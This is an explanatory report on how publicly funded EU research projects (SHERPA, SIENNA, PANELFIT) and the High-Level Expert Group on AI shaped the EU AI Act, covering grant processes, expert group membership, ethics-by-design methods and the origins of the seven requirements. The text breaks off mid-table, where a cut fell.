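# How publicly funded AI ethics research fed into European AI legislation, 2017–2026

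## How the EU funds research, takes advice and makes law

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. The law scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts this choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued.

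Between 2017 and 2021 the EU funded three research consortia, SHERPA, SIENNA and PANELFIT, to study the ethics of AI and related technologies. From June 2018 to July 2020 the Commission also took advice from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members wrote ethics guidelines and a self-assessment list for developers. The consortia and the expert group were separate and had different access to the officials who drafted the law.

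### Research grants

Horizon 2020 was the EU's research funding programme for 2014–2020, and Horizon Europe succeeded it for 2021–2027. The European Research Executive Agency, which manages many of the grants, counts more than 1,200 projects since 2014 that study AI or use it as a tool, with total funding of over €1.7 billion. About three quarters of these belong to a scheme for training doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The agency found the projects by searching titles, abstracts and keywords, and other bodies manage further projects, so the total is only a rough guide to the size of the field, but three consortia on ethics were clearly a small part of it.

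A grant begins with a call for proposals, in which the Commission describes a research topic and the results it hopes for. Universities, companies and other organisations form a consortium and write a joint proposal. Independent evaluators score the proposals, and the winners sign a grant agreement, a contract whose first annex describes the work they have promised. Each consortium appoints one of its members as coordinator, according to *Project management in Horizon 2020*, a guide from Austria's research funding agency, FFG. The coordinator deals with a project officer at the Commission and files a report within 60 days of the end of each reporting period.

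The money depends on these reports. Interim payments follow the periodic reports, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's guidance to applicants, and the Commission calculates the final sum from the last report and can ask for money back. The consortium also submits "deliverables", the studies, guidelines or other outputs listed in its contract. In *Project Management and Reporting*, Carvalho Suzuki (2019), a Commission official, told grant holders in Helsinki that the purpose of monitoring is to check that they carry out the work described in the annex and that the costs they claim are eligible. A project officer can therefore accept a deliverable on AI regulation even if nobody who drafts such regulation has read it.

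A Horizon 2020 project has no formal role in lawmaking. Its members can answer public consultations, send papers to officials and members of Parliament, and invite them to workshops, as any organisation can. A researcher from a project may also apply for a seat on an expert group, but the seat belongs to the researcher or the university and gives the project no standing.

### Expert groups

The European Commission sets up an expert group when it wants advice. Its *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) define such a group as a consultative body that meets more than once, and list the preparation of legislative proposals first among the matters on which it may advise. The rules do not cover the independent experts who evaluate research proposals and monitor projects. They also do not cover one-off meetings and conferences, so a project does not become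 an advisory body when an official speaks at its conference.

The Commission generally picks the group's members through a public call for applications. Some sit as individuals, who must act independently and declare their interests. Others represent an interest shared by several organisations, or a single company, university, campaign group or public authority. Members are normally unpaid. The group acts at the request of the Commission's departments, or of its chair with their agreement. It tries to reach its opinions by consensus. If it has to vote, a simple majority decides, and members who voted against or abstained may attach a document giving their reasons.

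Membership of a Commission expert group gives access to officials but no power over them. In its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, that the input of expert groups is "never binding" and that the Commission "closely interacts with expert groups and steers their work". It counted around 660 groups and 460 sub-groups on its register at the time, so expert groups are routine. Many of them deal with narrow technical questions.

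The AI group had the broader task of advising the European Commission on its AI strategy. Officials had reason to consider the group's policy advice because they had asked for it, and the Commission later wrote that the group's ideas "are guiding the upcoming legislative steps in AI". SHERPA, SIENNA and PANELFIT, by contrast, had contracts requiring them to deliver research to the Commission.

### From white paper to technical standards

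Much of the work on an EU law happens before the public sees a draft. The Commission may start with a white paper, which sets out options and invites reactions; it published one on AI in February 2020. It then holds a public consultation, in which anyone can answer questions online. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, as a general rule, it publishes a factual summary within eight weeks of a consultation closing, followed by a fuller report on all the consultations about the initiative. That report goes into an annex to the impact assessment, a study in which Commission staff compare the policy options and their likely costs and benefits.

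The Commission then sends Parliament and the Council its proposal, a complete draft law. The accompanying explanatory memorandum is supposed to describe whom the Commission consulted and how it collected and used expertise. These documents are the best public record of the drafting stage for anyone tracing an idea.

The text then goes to the European Parliament and the Council. In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's report and leads its work on the law until the process ends. The other political groups appoint "shadow rapporteurs", who coordinate their groups' amendments. Meanwhile, national governments negotiate a position in the Council. For the AI Act, this took until 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*.

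Parliament and the Council must then agree on an identical text, as Del Monte (2025) explains in *Understanding trilogue*. The treaties allow up to three formal readings. In practice, negotiators settle most laws in trilogues, which are informal talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and no file needed a third reading in Parliament's 2019–2024 term. Del Monte traces these talks to complaints that the formal process was slow and prone to gridlock. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, and the Council formally adopted it on 21 May 2024.

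The expert group's mandate ended in July 2020, nine months before the Commission published its proposal, so a former member who wanted to keep or remove a clause in 2022 had to write to members of Parliament and governments like anyone else.

An adopted law still leaves many details open. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires some AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Europe's standardisation organisations, where technical experts draft common specifications for industry, have the job of turning such phrases into procedures that engineers can follow. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one of the resulting standards, a company that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

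The standards for the AI Act came late. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lawmakers wrote that this delay and the slow creation of national authorities and testing bodies had burdened companies more than expected. They therefore postponed the main requirements.

### Risk tiers, articles and recitals

Lawmakers sorted uses of AI into four tiers of risk. They banned nine practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, from December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The second tier is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on loans. The companies that provide these systems must meet binding requirements before putting them on the market. The requirements apply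 from 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The third tier has disclosure duties, such as making sure people know that they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else, including spam filters and AI in video games, has no new rules. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie many other systems, have had separate obligations since August 2025.

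A sentence's place in the law matters as much as the tier. An EU regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers give their reasons. The articles that follow contain the duties.

Article 14, on human oversight, is a typical article. Providers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article uses "shall" throughout. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as of 27 July 2026, has the same wording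 as the 2024 text, so the amendment changed when the duty applies but not what it requires.

In Recital 27 of the text they adopted in 2024, the European Parliament and Council recall the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, list their seven headings and define most of them in a sentence each. One heading, societal and environmental well-being, covers sustainable development of AI and attention to its long-term effects on society and democracy. The verbs are softer here. Developers "should" apply the principles "when possible", and companies, academics and standards bodies are "encouraged" to take them into account for voluntary codes and standards. Parliament and the Council call the seven items "non-binding ethical principles", although the group had called them "requirements".

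Recitals, the paragraphs in the preamble to an EU act, do not bind companies. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), a Swedish case about cattle breeding, the European Court of Justice held that the preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. Recitals can, however, help courts settle the meaning of an ambiguous article, according to *Recital (EU)*, a glossary entry from EUPATI, a training programme for patients. A judge unsure what "effectively overseen" requires could consult *Recital 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers the same subject but uses "should" where the corresponding article uses "shall". An ethics principle that appears only in a recital, with no related article, gives a judge very little to interpret.

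### Four levels of influence

The claim that researchers "influenced" the AI Act can mean that they had contact with lawmakers, that lawmakers cited them, that the law's wording resembles theirs, or that the law would have been different without them. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for one does not establish those that follow.

Contact is the easiest to show. Minutes, attendance lists, letters or a formal appointment are enough if they name the people who worked on the law. The expert group's status is enough to show contact with the Commission. A funded project's report to its project officer proves contact with the officials who manage research, but a claim of contact with lawmakers needs further evidence, such as a meeting with the department that drafted the Act or with a rapporteur's office. After an expert group closes, the Commission keeps its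 minutes on the public register for five years and then archives them, although people can still request them. If the Commission closed the AI group when its mandate ended, the group's minutes left the register in mid-2025.

A work counts as cited only if it is named in an official document, meaning the white paper, the impact assessment, the explanatory memorandum or the law itself. Recital 27 is a very clear example. But officials may cite a work because it shaped their thinking or because it lends authority to a decision they had already made, and the reference looks the same in both cases. A missing citation is also weak evidence that officials ignored a work. In a 2017 decision on expert groups, the European Ombudsman made recommendations meant to let the public know "whose viewpoints influenced the Commission". The Commission later replied that it gives staff no guidance on telling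 a group how its advice was used. It does give feedback to people who answer public consultations, so a project that submitted a consultation response may have left a clearer trace than one that briefed an official in person.

To establish resemblance, one has to compare the texts and check that the researchers' version came first. The comparison should include successive drafts, because a phrase in the Commission's proposal suggests a different route of influence from one that Parliament added later. A match is stronger evidence the more unusual it is. "Human oversight" is common enough to have come from many places. A coined term, an odd grouping of items or a list in the same order is harder to explain by chance, especially if no other submission to lawmakers contained it.

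Evidence that advice changed a law is always indirect, because no one can observe the law that would have been written without it. The strongest evidence would be an internal draft from before the advice that lacks the clause, a later draft that has it, and an official who worked on both and can say why it changed. Interviews with drafters help, though officials may be polite about advisers, who may themselves overstate their influence. Researchers also have to rule out other possible sources of the clause, such as existing laws, company lobbying, campaign groups and other governments' plans. The expert group is a particularly difficult case because the Commission steers the work of its groups. A match between advice and law may mean that officials took up the group's idea, or that the group wrote down what officials already wanted.

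## The Horizon 2020 ethics projects, 2017–2021

SIENNA, SHERPA and PANELFIT began work between October 2017 and November 2018, more than two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. All three promised guidance for people who do research or build technology, and some advice on regulation. SHERPA's work plan included terms of reference for a possible regulator, and PANELFIT's included suggestions for improving existing rules.

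### Money and partners

| Project | Dates | Coordinator | EU grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIENNA | October 2017 – March 2021 | University of Twente, Netherlands | €3,996,787.50 | Human genomics, human enhancement, AI and robotics |
| SHERPA | May 2018 – October 2021 | De Montfort University, UK | €2,865,947 | AI combined with the analysis of very large datasets |
| PANELFIT | November 2018 – April 2022 | University of the Basque Country, Spain | €2,798,031 | Data protection in digital research and innovation |

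Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, led SIENNA. Bernd Stahl led SHERPA, according to CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research projects. A 2021 PANELFIT brochure lists Carlos María Romeo Casabona, a professor of criminal law, as the project's coordinator. PANELFIT's grant originally ran to October 2021, but the project's *Objectives* gives 30 April 2022 as the end date.

All the money came from Science with and for Society, a part of Horizon 2020. Each project held a "coordination and support action", a grant for work that accompanies research, such as networking, guidance and training. One of the programme's aims, according to CORDIS, was to "promote an ethics framework for research and innovation".

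The three grants add up to about €9.7 million, but not all of this paid for work on AI. Only SHERPA was entirely about AI. AI was one of three fields in SIENNA and one of several technologies in PANELFIT.

The consortia mixed universities with other kinds of organisation. SIENNA had 11 core partners, including a Polish human rights foundation and universities in Brazil, China and South Africa. Twente received almost half of SIENNA's funding. SHERPA's 11 partners came from six European countries and included a Finnish cybersecurity company, the Dutch standards institute and an artist. PANELFIT included two authorities that enforce data protection law, Spain's national regulator and that of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The Spanish regulator's planned share of the funding was only €3,288, according to *Participatory Approaches to a New Ethical and Legal Framework for ICT*, an Opendata,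 web and dolomites page that republishes CORDIS data.

Several organisations worked on more than one project. Trilateral Research, a private company in London, helped Twente coordinate SIENNA, according to Uppsala University's *SIENNA* (2017). It also had the largest share of SHERPA's budget, ahead of the coordinator, according to figures in Opendata, web and dolomites' *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)*. Its shares of the two budgets total about €1 million, compared with about €2.3 million for Twente. The EUREC Office, which serves a European network of research ethics committees, was the only organisation in all three projects.

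According to *Sustainability plan* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues, 2021), SIENNA's own report on its legacy, the shared partners kept SIENNA and SHERPA well informed of each other's work. The coordinators of the three projects met regularly, and their communications staff met every month. This contact made it easier to reuse results, but it also means that a position found in both SHERPA's and SIENNA's reports did not come from two independent teams. Brey, for instance, was a main author of SHERPA's guidelines while coordinating SIENNA.

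### What the projects studied

Earlier EU grants had paid for some of the groundwork. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, ETICA identified ethical issues in 11 emerging technologies, including AI and robotics, and ranked them. SATORI, a project from the EU's previous research programme, worked on ethical impact assessment, the study of a technology's likely ethical effects before people use it. Rodrigues and colleagues note that SIENNA's ethical analysis drew on SATORI.

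SHERPA studied "smart information systems", its term for AI combined with big data analytics. Its researchers began with ten case studies of areas where organisations already used such systems, including insurance, agriculture, electricity grids, cybersecurity and the running of four large European cities. They examined five more areas through policy scenarios, which describe a plausible future to give policymakers something concrete to discuss. The consortium also studied the systems' security, particularly attacks that corrupt the data used to train a model.

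The project then took its findings to outsiders. According to SHERPA's final report on CORDIS, it had a stakeholder board of about 30 people representing different interests and a wider contact list of more than 1,000 names. The researchers ran an online survey and a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the others. They also held 35 interviews, 14 about SHERPA's draft proposals and 21 about the ethical issues in general, according to a SHERPA interview report. These methods can show which concerns experts and affected groups share, but not how often the harms occur. People who agree to sit on a board about AI ethics are also likely to be more worried about it than most.

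SIENNA did the same studies for each of its three fields. For AI and robotics, partners reviewed the technology, analysed the law, surveyed professional ethics codes and examined the ethical issues. The project also commissioned telephone surveys in 11 countries and held citizen panels in five EU countries. The project's official record, CORDIS's *Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact*, includes 35 reports.

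SIENNA's legal and ethical work relied on partners in each country. The Berkman Klein Center (2021), a research centre at Harvard University, wrote the reports on existing law, ethics codes, and academic articles and news coverage in the United States. SIENNA's core team combined such national reports into a larger one. But in the ethical analysis of AI, SIENNA's researchers described their studies of public debate in twelve countries as only a "minor contribution" to the result, and expected to return to them later. They also avoided moral judgments and solutions at that stage, so the project's proposals came near the end.

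PANELFIT aimed to help researchers, companies and citizens adapt to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since May 2018, and to other new digital rules. Its main output was a set of online guidelines on data protection in research, which readers could consult at different levels of detail. General parts cover the GDPR's principles and people's rights over their data, and separate parts cover AI, biometrics, location data, the Internet of Things and social media. Researchers can check their own compliance with questionnaires and checklists.

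The consortium also wrote a code of conduct, a handbook for journalists and an information pack for citizens, with versions for vulnerable groups. During the Covid-19 pandemic its researchers published on tracking apps and vaccination certificates, work it had not planned in 2018.

The part of PANELFIT's work closest to AI legislation was a "critical analysis" of gaps in existing rules. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, this analysis offers possible solutions "that have been introduced in drafts" of laws such as the AI Act. This wording does not make clear whether the solutions came from PANELFIT or its researchers found them in the drafts. Both are possible, because the project ran for a year after the Commission published its proposal for the Act.

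### From guidelines to ethics by design

SHERPA and SIENNA's most practical product was ethics by design, a method that turns ethical principles into tasks at each stage of building a system. It began as two sets of guidelines, one for developers and one for the organisations that use AI.

For *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS*, Brey, Lundgren and colleagues (2019) looked at more than 70 existing sets of guidelines and analysed 25 of them closely. They wanted instructions that an organisation could act on, while many of the existing texts offered only general values. They took their own general values from the expert group's ethics guidelines, published seven months earlier, and kept the seven requirements with small changes, so in this case the expert group influenced the funded project.

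Recital 27 of the AI Act follows the expert group's seven headings. SHERPA and SIENNA had both changed those headings, so the recital's list did not come from either project. The expert group's first heading was "human agency and oversight". Brey and colleagues replaced it with "human agency, liberty, and dignity" and moved human oversight under accountability. SIENNA's researchers later reduced the list to six principles, one of them "accountability and oversight", and dropped the separate heading for technical robustness and safety.

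For developers, Brey and colleagues attached the requirements to CRISP-DM, a widely used procedure for data projects with six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. For organisations that buy and run AI systems, they combined COBIT and ITIL, two frameworks for managing companies' information technology, into a model that runs from board-level governance through purchase and installation to monitoring. Both sets of guidelines end with ten special topics, including medical data, defence, and systems that recognise emotions.

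The team revised the drafts after a workshop in July 2019 and three rounds of stakeholder comments. Such comments can show whether the advice is clear and realistic, but not whether teams that follow it build better systems. Brey and colleagues thought ethics officers and managers could use the guidelines immediately, but system developers perhaps could not. They left training and more detailed instructions to SIENNA.

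SIENNA's researchers first made the method more general. In *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics*, they proposed a version for any development process and specific versions for CRISP-DM, Agile and the V-Model. Agile teams build software in short, repeated cycles, while teams using the V-Model pair each design stage with a later test.

The most complete explanation of the method is by Dainow and Brey (2021), in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission's research department requested for applicants to Horizon Europe. Following it is voluntary. Dainow and Brey arrange the method in five layers, from abstract to concrete:

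- principles, such as fairness or transparency;
- ethical requirements, which are conditions the system or the development process must meet;
- guidelines, which are mostly tasks for particular points in development;
- the team's own way of working, such as Agile, into which it fits those tasks;
- tools and methods for carrying out the tasks.

The guidelines follow six phases that Dainow and Brey consider common to AI projects. A team specifies its objectives, specifies its requirements, makes a high-level design, collects and prepares data, builds the system in detail, and tests it. The team can repeat phases and need not follow a fixed order.

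Suppose a bank wants a system to decide on personal loans, and the principle is fairness. Dainow and Brey define fairness as equal rights and opportunities, with no one gaining or losing undeservedly. A developer cannot program that definition directly, but one of the ethical requirements under fairness is to avoid bias in the input data, the modelling and the design of the algorithm. Applicants for research funding must specify how they will ensure that data about people are representative of the target population, or sufficiently neutral.

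The bank's team starts with the system's objectives. It asks whether the system could discriminate unfairly or put some people at a social or political disadvantage, and changes the objectives if so. It should also consult people the system will affect, because they may know of problems the developers don't. When the team specifies its requirements, it checks whether its usual tools are good enough. According to Dainow and Brey, correcting a biased dataset is no longer enough, and developers must also document that they did it and how.

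In the high-level design, the team sets up a formal process for choosing data. It assesses each source before importing the data, and it designs an auditable record of how it selects, obtains, stores and uses the data. It also plans checks to run after each import, since datasets may be incomplete and importing can alter them. The team then runs these checks as it collects and prepares the loan records. If the team uses CRISP-DM, most of this falls under data understanding and data preparation. A suitable tool is a datasheet for datasets, a standard form in which developers record where a dataset came from and what it contains.

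This chain gives the bank's developers specific tasks and an auditor something to inspect, but it does not establish whether the loans are fair. A dataset can represent past applicants accurately and still contain years of unfair refusals, which the system would learn to repeat. Dainow and Brey partly address this with a separate requirement on fair impacts, under which a team must also reduce harm to groups from causes other than biased data. Meeting that requirement takes more judgment than checking a data source.

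Other steps also depend on judgment. At the requirements stage, Dainow and Brey recommend an ethical risk assessment, and give a standard from SATORI as an example. They would require an explanation for every decision a loan system makes, but less transparency from a system that manages appointments. If a team cannot meet a requirement for technical reasons, whether the project may go ahead depends partly on how important the requirement is. The project should stop if an objective is fundamentally incompatible with the principles.

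Someone must have the authority to make these decisions. In a small company this could be a part-time job for a senior developer, and in a large one the job of a whole department. In a later SHERPA report, Erden, Marchiori and Brey discuss practical obstacles, including missing skills, poor fit with the tools teams prefer, and resistance from developers.

### SHERPA's final recommendations

Ethics by design was mainly advice to organisations, but SHERPA ended with nine recommendations that also covered public policy. The consortium started from the view that AI consists of overlapping "ecosystems" of technologies, people and institutions. It argued that society needs clear concepts, a lasting knowledge base and a governance framework to steer them.

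The group on concepts has a single recommendation, to use clear and appropriate definitions of AI. Five recommendations concern knowledge:

- develop a baseline for AI impact assessments;
- promote ethics by design among EU-funded researchers;
- create training and education that include ethics and human rights;
- bring research on AI ethics into technical standards;
- analyse the security of machine learning systems.

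On governance, SHERPA recommended a regulatory framework with means of enforcement, an independent EU agency for AI, and AI ethics officers in organisations. *SHERPA Final Recommendations*, an entry on the research ethics website The Embassy of Good Science, describes the proposed framework as mandatory.

SHERPA directed each recommendation at particular institutions, and the one on impact assessments at the Commission. It argued that there was still no universally accepted baseline for what such an assessment should contain, despite much academic work and the expert group's own assessment list. It therefore wanted guidance on the process, how to measure impacts, how to determine a system's level of risk, and which issues to cover.

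SHERPA proposed to the Commission, Parliament and the Council that the coming AI legislation provide for ethics officers. It modelled the role on the data protection officer, whom the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint. The ethics officer would need technical understanding and knowledge of ethics and human rights, and would advise on the development and possible use of AI systems.

SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* recommended that the Commission's research department and the agency that manages research grants train researchers in AI ethics and require evidence of ethical use in applications for Horizon Europe funding. The projects already dealt with these officials, who could change their own application forms without a new law.

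The recommendation to regulate AI is weaker evidence of influence. SHERPA's proposal for an agency referred to a legislative framework "expected 2021", so the consortium already knew that a legislative proposal was coming. The recommendations could have affected the law's content, but they came too late to explain why the Commission decided to legislate.

### SIENNA's list of its own weaknesses

In a 2019 editorial, the three projects presented their collaboration as an effort to help policymakers and "to maximise our joint policy impact", as SHERPA reported. SIENNA's contract gave this aim less support. In August 2020 Trilateral Research listed the strengths and weaknesses that would affect SIENNA's legacy, and the partners discussed and updated the list that November. Rodrigues and colleagues include among the weaknesses "Less emphasis on influencing policy and governance in the DoA", the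 Description of Action annexed to the grant agreement.

The admission is fairly credible, because a consortium has little reason to volunteer a weakness in a report to its funder. It is also vague, because the partners did not say what they were comparing the emphasis with. They partly blamed the contract, although a consortium writes the proposal on which its contract is based. They counted cooperation with policymakers, especially through public consultations, among SIENNA's strengths, so they were not admitting to having ignored them. But the admission suggests that this work had to compete for staff time with the reports SIENNA owed under its contract.

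Timing was another weakness, because the project's proposals came late and some results were slow to reach the public. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) collected SIENNA's main proposals on AI, including ethics by design. The report was delivered on 26 February 2021 but stayed under embargo until 1 September, more than four months after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. Commission staff had the report from February, and SIENNA had consulted the public on drafts for two weeks in January, but the embargo kept the finished version from most other people during the first months of debate on the proposal.

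The partners also thought they had too few members from industry, science and engineering. This was a handicap for ethics by design, which only works if developers adopt it. Other entries concern staff changes, delays in amending the contract, partners who contacted the same stakeholders twice, and methodological problems that affected the depth of some studies.

The outside threats Rodrigues and colleagues mention include possible conflict with other guidelines and the lack of a fixed owner for the results once the project ended. SHERPA's answer for ethics by design was to develop a training programme and sell it through ORBIT, a non-profit spin-out company, according to CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)*. A successor project, TechEthos, planned to adapt the method to other technologies, according to its *Adopting Ethics by Design*.

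## The expert group and its ethics guidelines, 2018–2019

Unlike the three funded projects, the expert group worked with DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy, which later drafted the AI Act.

Under its April 2018 AI strategy, the Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments. The fullest inside account of the guidelines is *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Smuha coordinated the group at DG Connect and wrote in her own name, but she was defending a process she had helped to run.

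The Commission wanted voluntary guidelines quickly. The group first met on 28 June 2018 and had to deliver a draft by the end of the year and a final text by March 2019. According to Smuha, another Commission expert group, on digital change in the labour market, also had nine months but only nine members. The 52 AI experts met nine times before adopting the guidelines, and some criticised the timetable.

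### The members

The Commission published its call for experts on 9 March 2018. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, later gave the European Parliament the selection criteria in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022). Applicants needed experience in AI and good English. Those applying as individuals also had to be free of conflicts of interest, and those applying on behalf of a shared interest had to show that they could represent it. According to Smuha, the 52 people chosen came from 28 countries and 44% were women.

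Counts of the group's industry representatives vary. In *No red lines*, an article published when the guidelines came out, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With lobbying associations included, they counted 26, half of the group. They also counted four specialists in ethics and ten members from consumer and civil rights groups.

Breton counted 23 people from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies. His figures are for the final membership of 50, after the Commission had replaced some departing members from a reserve list. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), from the news site EUobserver, lists 26 business representatives, 21 academics, 6 civil society organisations and 3 public agencies. Its total of 56 probably includes both the people who left and their replacements.

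On these counts industry had between 46% and 50% of the seats, which is not a majority. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a member on the group, complained that the Commission had appointed "a majority of business representatives". Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* was right, though, that there were only a handful of civil society representatives. In Breton's figures, industry outnumbered them by almost four to one.

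The number of ethicists in the group also depends on who counts as one. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* names Mark Coeckelbergh, Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger, but also Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy.

Breton said that even the guidelines went well beyond ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. Smuha similarly argues that it made sense to involve companies because the guidelines relied on them to comply voluntarily. These are good reasons to include companies, but they don't explain why companies needed about half the seats. EUobserver reports that internal documents show the Commission first planned for more experts from civil society and fewer from business.

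Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC on the group, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect present three times. It had its own expert, it belonged to the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on its supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection. According to EUobserver, the European Trade Union Confederation struggled to get a seat and obtained one only after a smaller union withdrew. Its representative, Thibault Weber, complained that "we don't even know the criteria". The public call listed the criteria but did not show how the Commission weighed applicants against each other.

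### Funding ties

The Commission checked for conflicts of interest only among members who sat as individuals. These members submitted declarations, which Breton says officials examined. The Commission refused EUobserver's request for the declarations because they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the checks were.

EUobserver's search of public information found that at least nine academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Floridi ran a research laboratory at Oxford that Google and Microsoft funded. In 2019 he also joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institution for EU studies, throughout his time in the group.

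Floridi and Renda both rejected the suggestion of a conflict of interest. Floridi said that his funders had no influence on his research or advice. Renda said that Google had taken no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his work. Access Now also receives money from technology companies, but its policy analyst Daniel Leufer pointed out that it had still pushed for regulation.

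Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that industry funding affects expert advice through self-selection. Critics of the technology industry are less likely to apply for posts it pays for, so its supporters' views become over-represented among the academics available to advise governments, even if the money changes nobody's mind. This is a plausible account of how the pool of candidates forms, but it does not show that any particular sentence in the guidelines came from a company.

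### The sources of the principles

On the day of the call for experts, another Commission advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, issued its own proposals. According to Smuha, this panel of academics gave the expert group its first theoretical input with its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018). The panel's representative presented the statement at the expert group's first meeting.

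The panel had proposed nine basic principles derived from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The expert group also started from these texts, but it drew up its own list of principles using the work of AI4People, a separate initiative with 13 authors, led by Floridi.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence adopted five principles from AI4People in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) and credited AI4People with proposing and justifying them. AI4People had collected the panel's principles and 36 others, from sources including a UK House of Lords committee and the engineers' association IEEE. It sorted them under four headings that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medicine: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It then added a fifth, "explicability", which combines being able to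 understand a system with being able to hold someone accountable for it.

The list of principles therefore came from AI4People, while the panel on ethics contributed the emphasis on fundamental rights and some of the source material. The draft does not mention SHERPA, SIENNA or PANELFIT when it explains where the principles came from, although all three projects had begun by then.

The panel's statement was publicly funded, since the panel advised the Commission and the Commission's research department published its work. AI4People's funding is less clear. EUobserver reports that Floridi declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while on the expert group, but it does not name the paper. AI4People's article fits this description but may not be the paper in question. Even if it is, four of the five headings were already standard in medical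 ethics, so they cannot have originated with the technology companies.

Floridi and Virginia Dignum, who both co-wrote the AI4People framework, were members of the expert group when it adopted that framework. The group justified its choice by citing the benefits of agreeing on a common set of principles instead of adding another.

By April 2019 the group had dropped beneficence from its five principles, leaving four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha counts this among the group's most controversial points and says that the two sides of the debate often did not match the division between industry, academia and campaigners.

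### From ten requirements to seven

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018. *Input sought on AI ethics* (Research Professional News, 2018) gave 18 January as the closing date for comments, but the consultation ran until 1 February, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The consultation drew more than 500 comments. National governments gave their views at a meeting on 22 January, and the group's members raised further points.

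Readers disagreed about the tone, which some found too negative about AI and others too optimistic. Where readers agreed, the group could act on their comments. It put more emphasis on context, since an ethical problem in medicine may not arise in music recommendation. It dropped the idea of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" in favour of guidelines for all AI used in Europe, wherever it was made. It also added a section on trade-offs between conflicting requirements.

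The most important change concerned law. In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components. It had to have an "ethical purpose", which included respect for fundamental rights and existing regulation, and it had to be technically robust. Many commenters objected that this mixed up legal duties with ethical ones, and could suggest that ethics might stand in for regulation. The group set up a small legal task force to remove the confusion. In the final text, trustworthy AI has three components:

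- lawful, meaning that it complies with all applicable laws;
- ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values;
- robust, both technically and in its social setting.

The group then gave guidance only on the ethical and robust components. It stated that AI must comply with the law but did not explain what the law required. Access Now criticised this omission and asked the Commission to map the existing laws that applied to AI and identify the gaps. Smuha defends the group, arguing that the Commission had asked it to give its views on regulation in its other report.

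The final guidelines have three chapters. In the first, the group derived the four principles from fundamental rights. In the second, it turned the principles into seven requirements, and in the third, it turned the requirements into a list of questions for developers, which the Commission agreed to test with companies and public bodies. The principle of explicability, for example, becomes the requirement of transparency, which covers keeping a record of how a system reached a decision, being able to explain the decision, and telling people that they are dealing with AI.

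The draft had ten requirements in alphabetical order. Matching them by subject shows how the group arrived at seven.

| Requirement in April 2019 | What it covers | Closest headings in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability | Robustness; safety |
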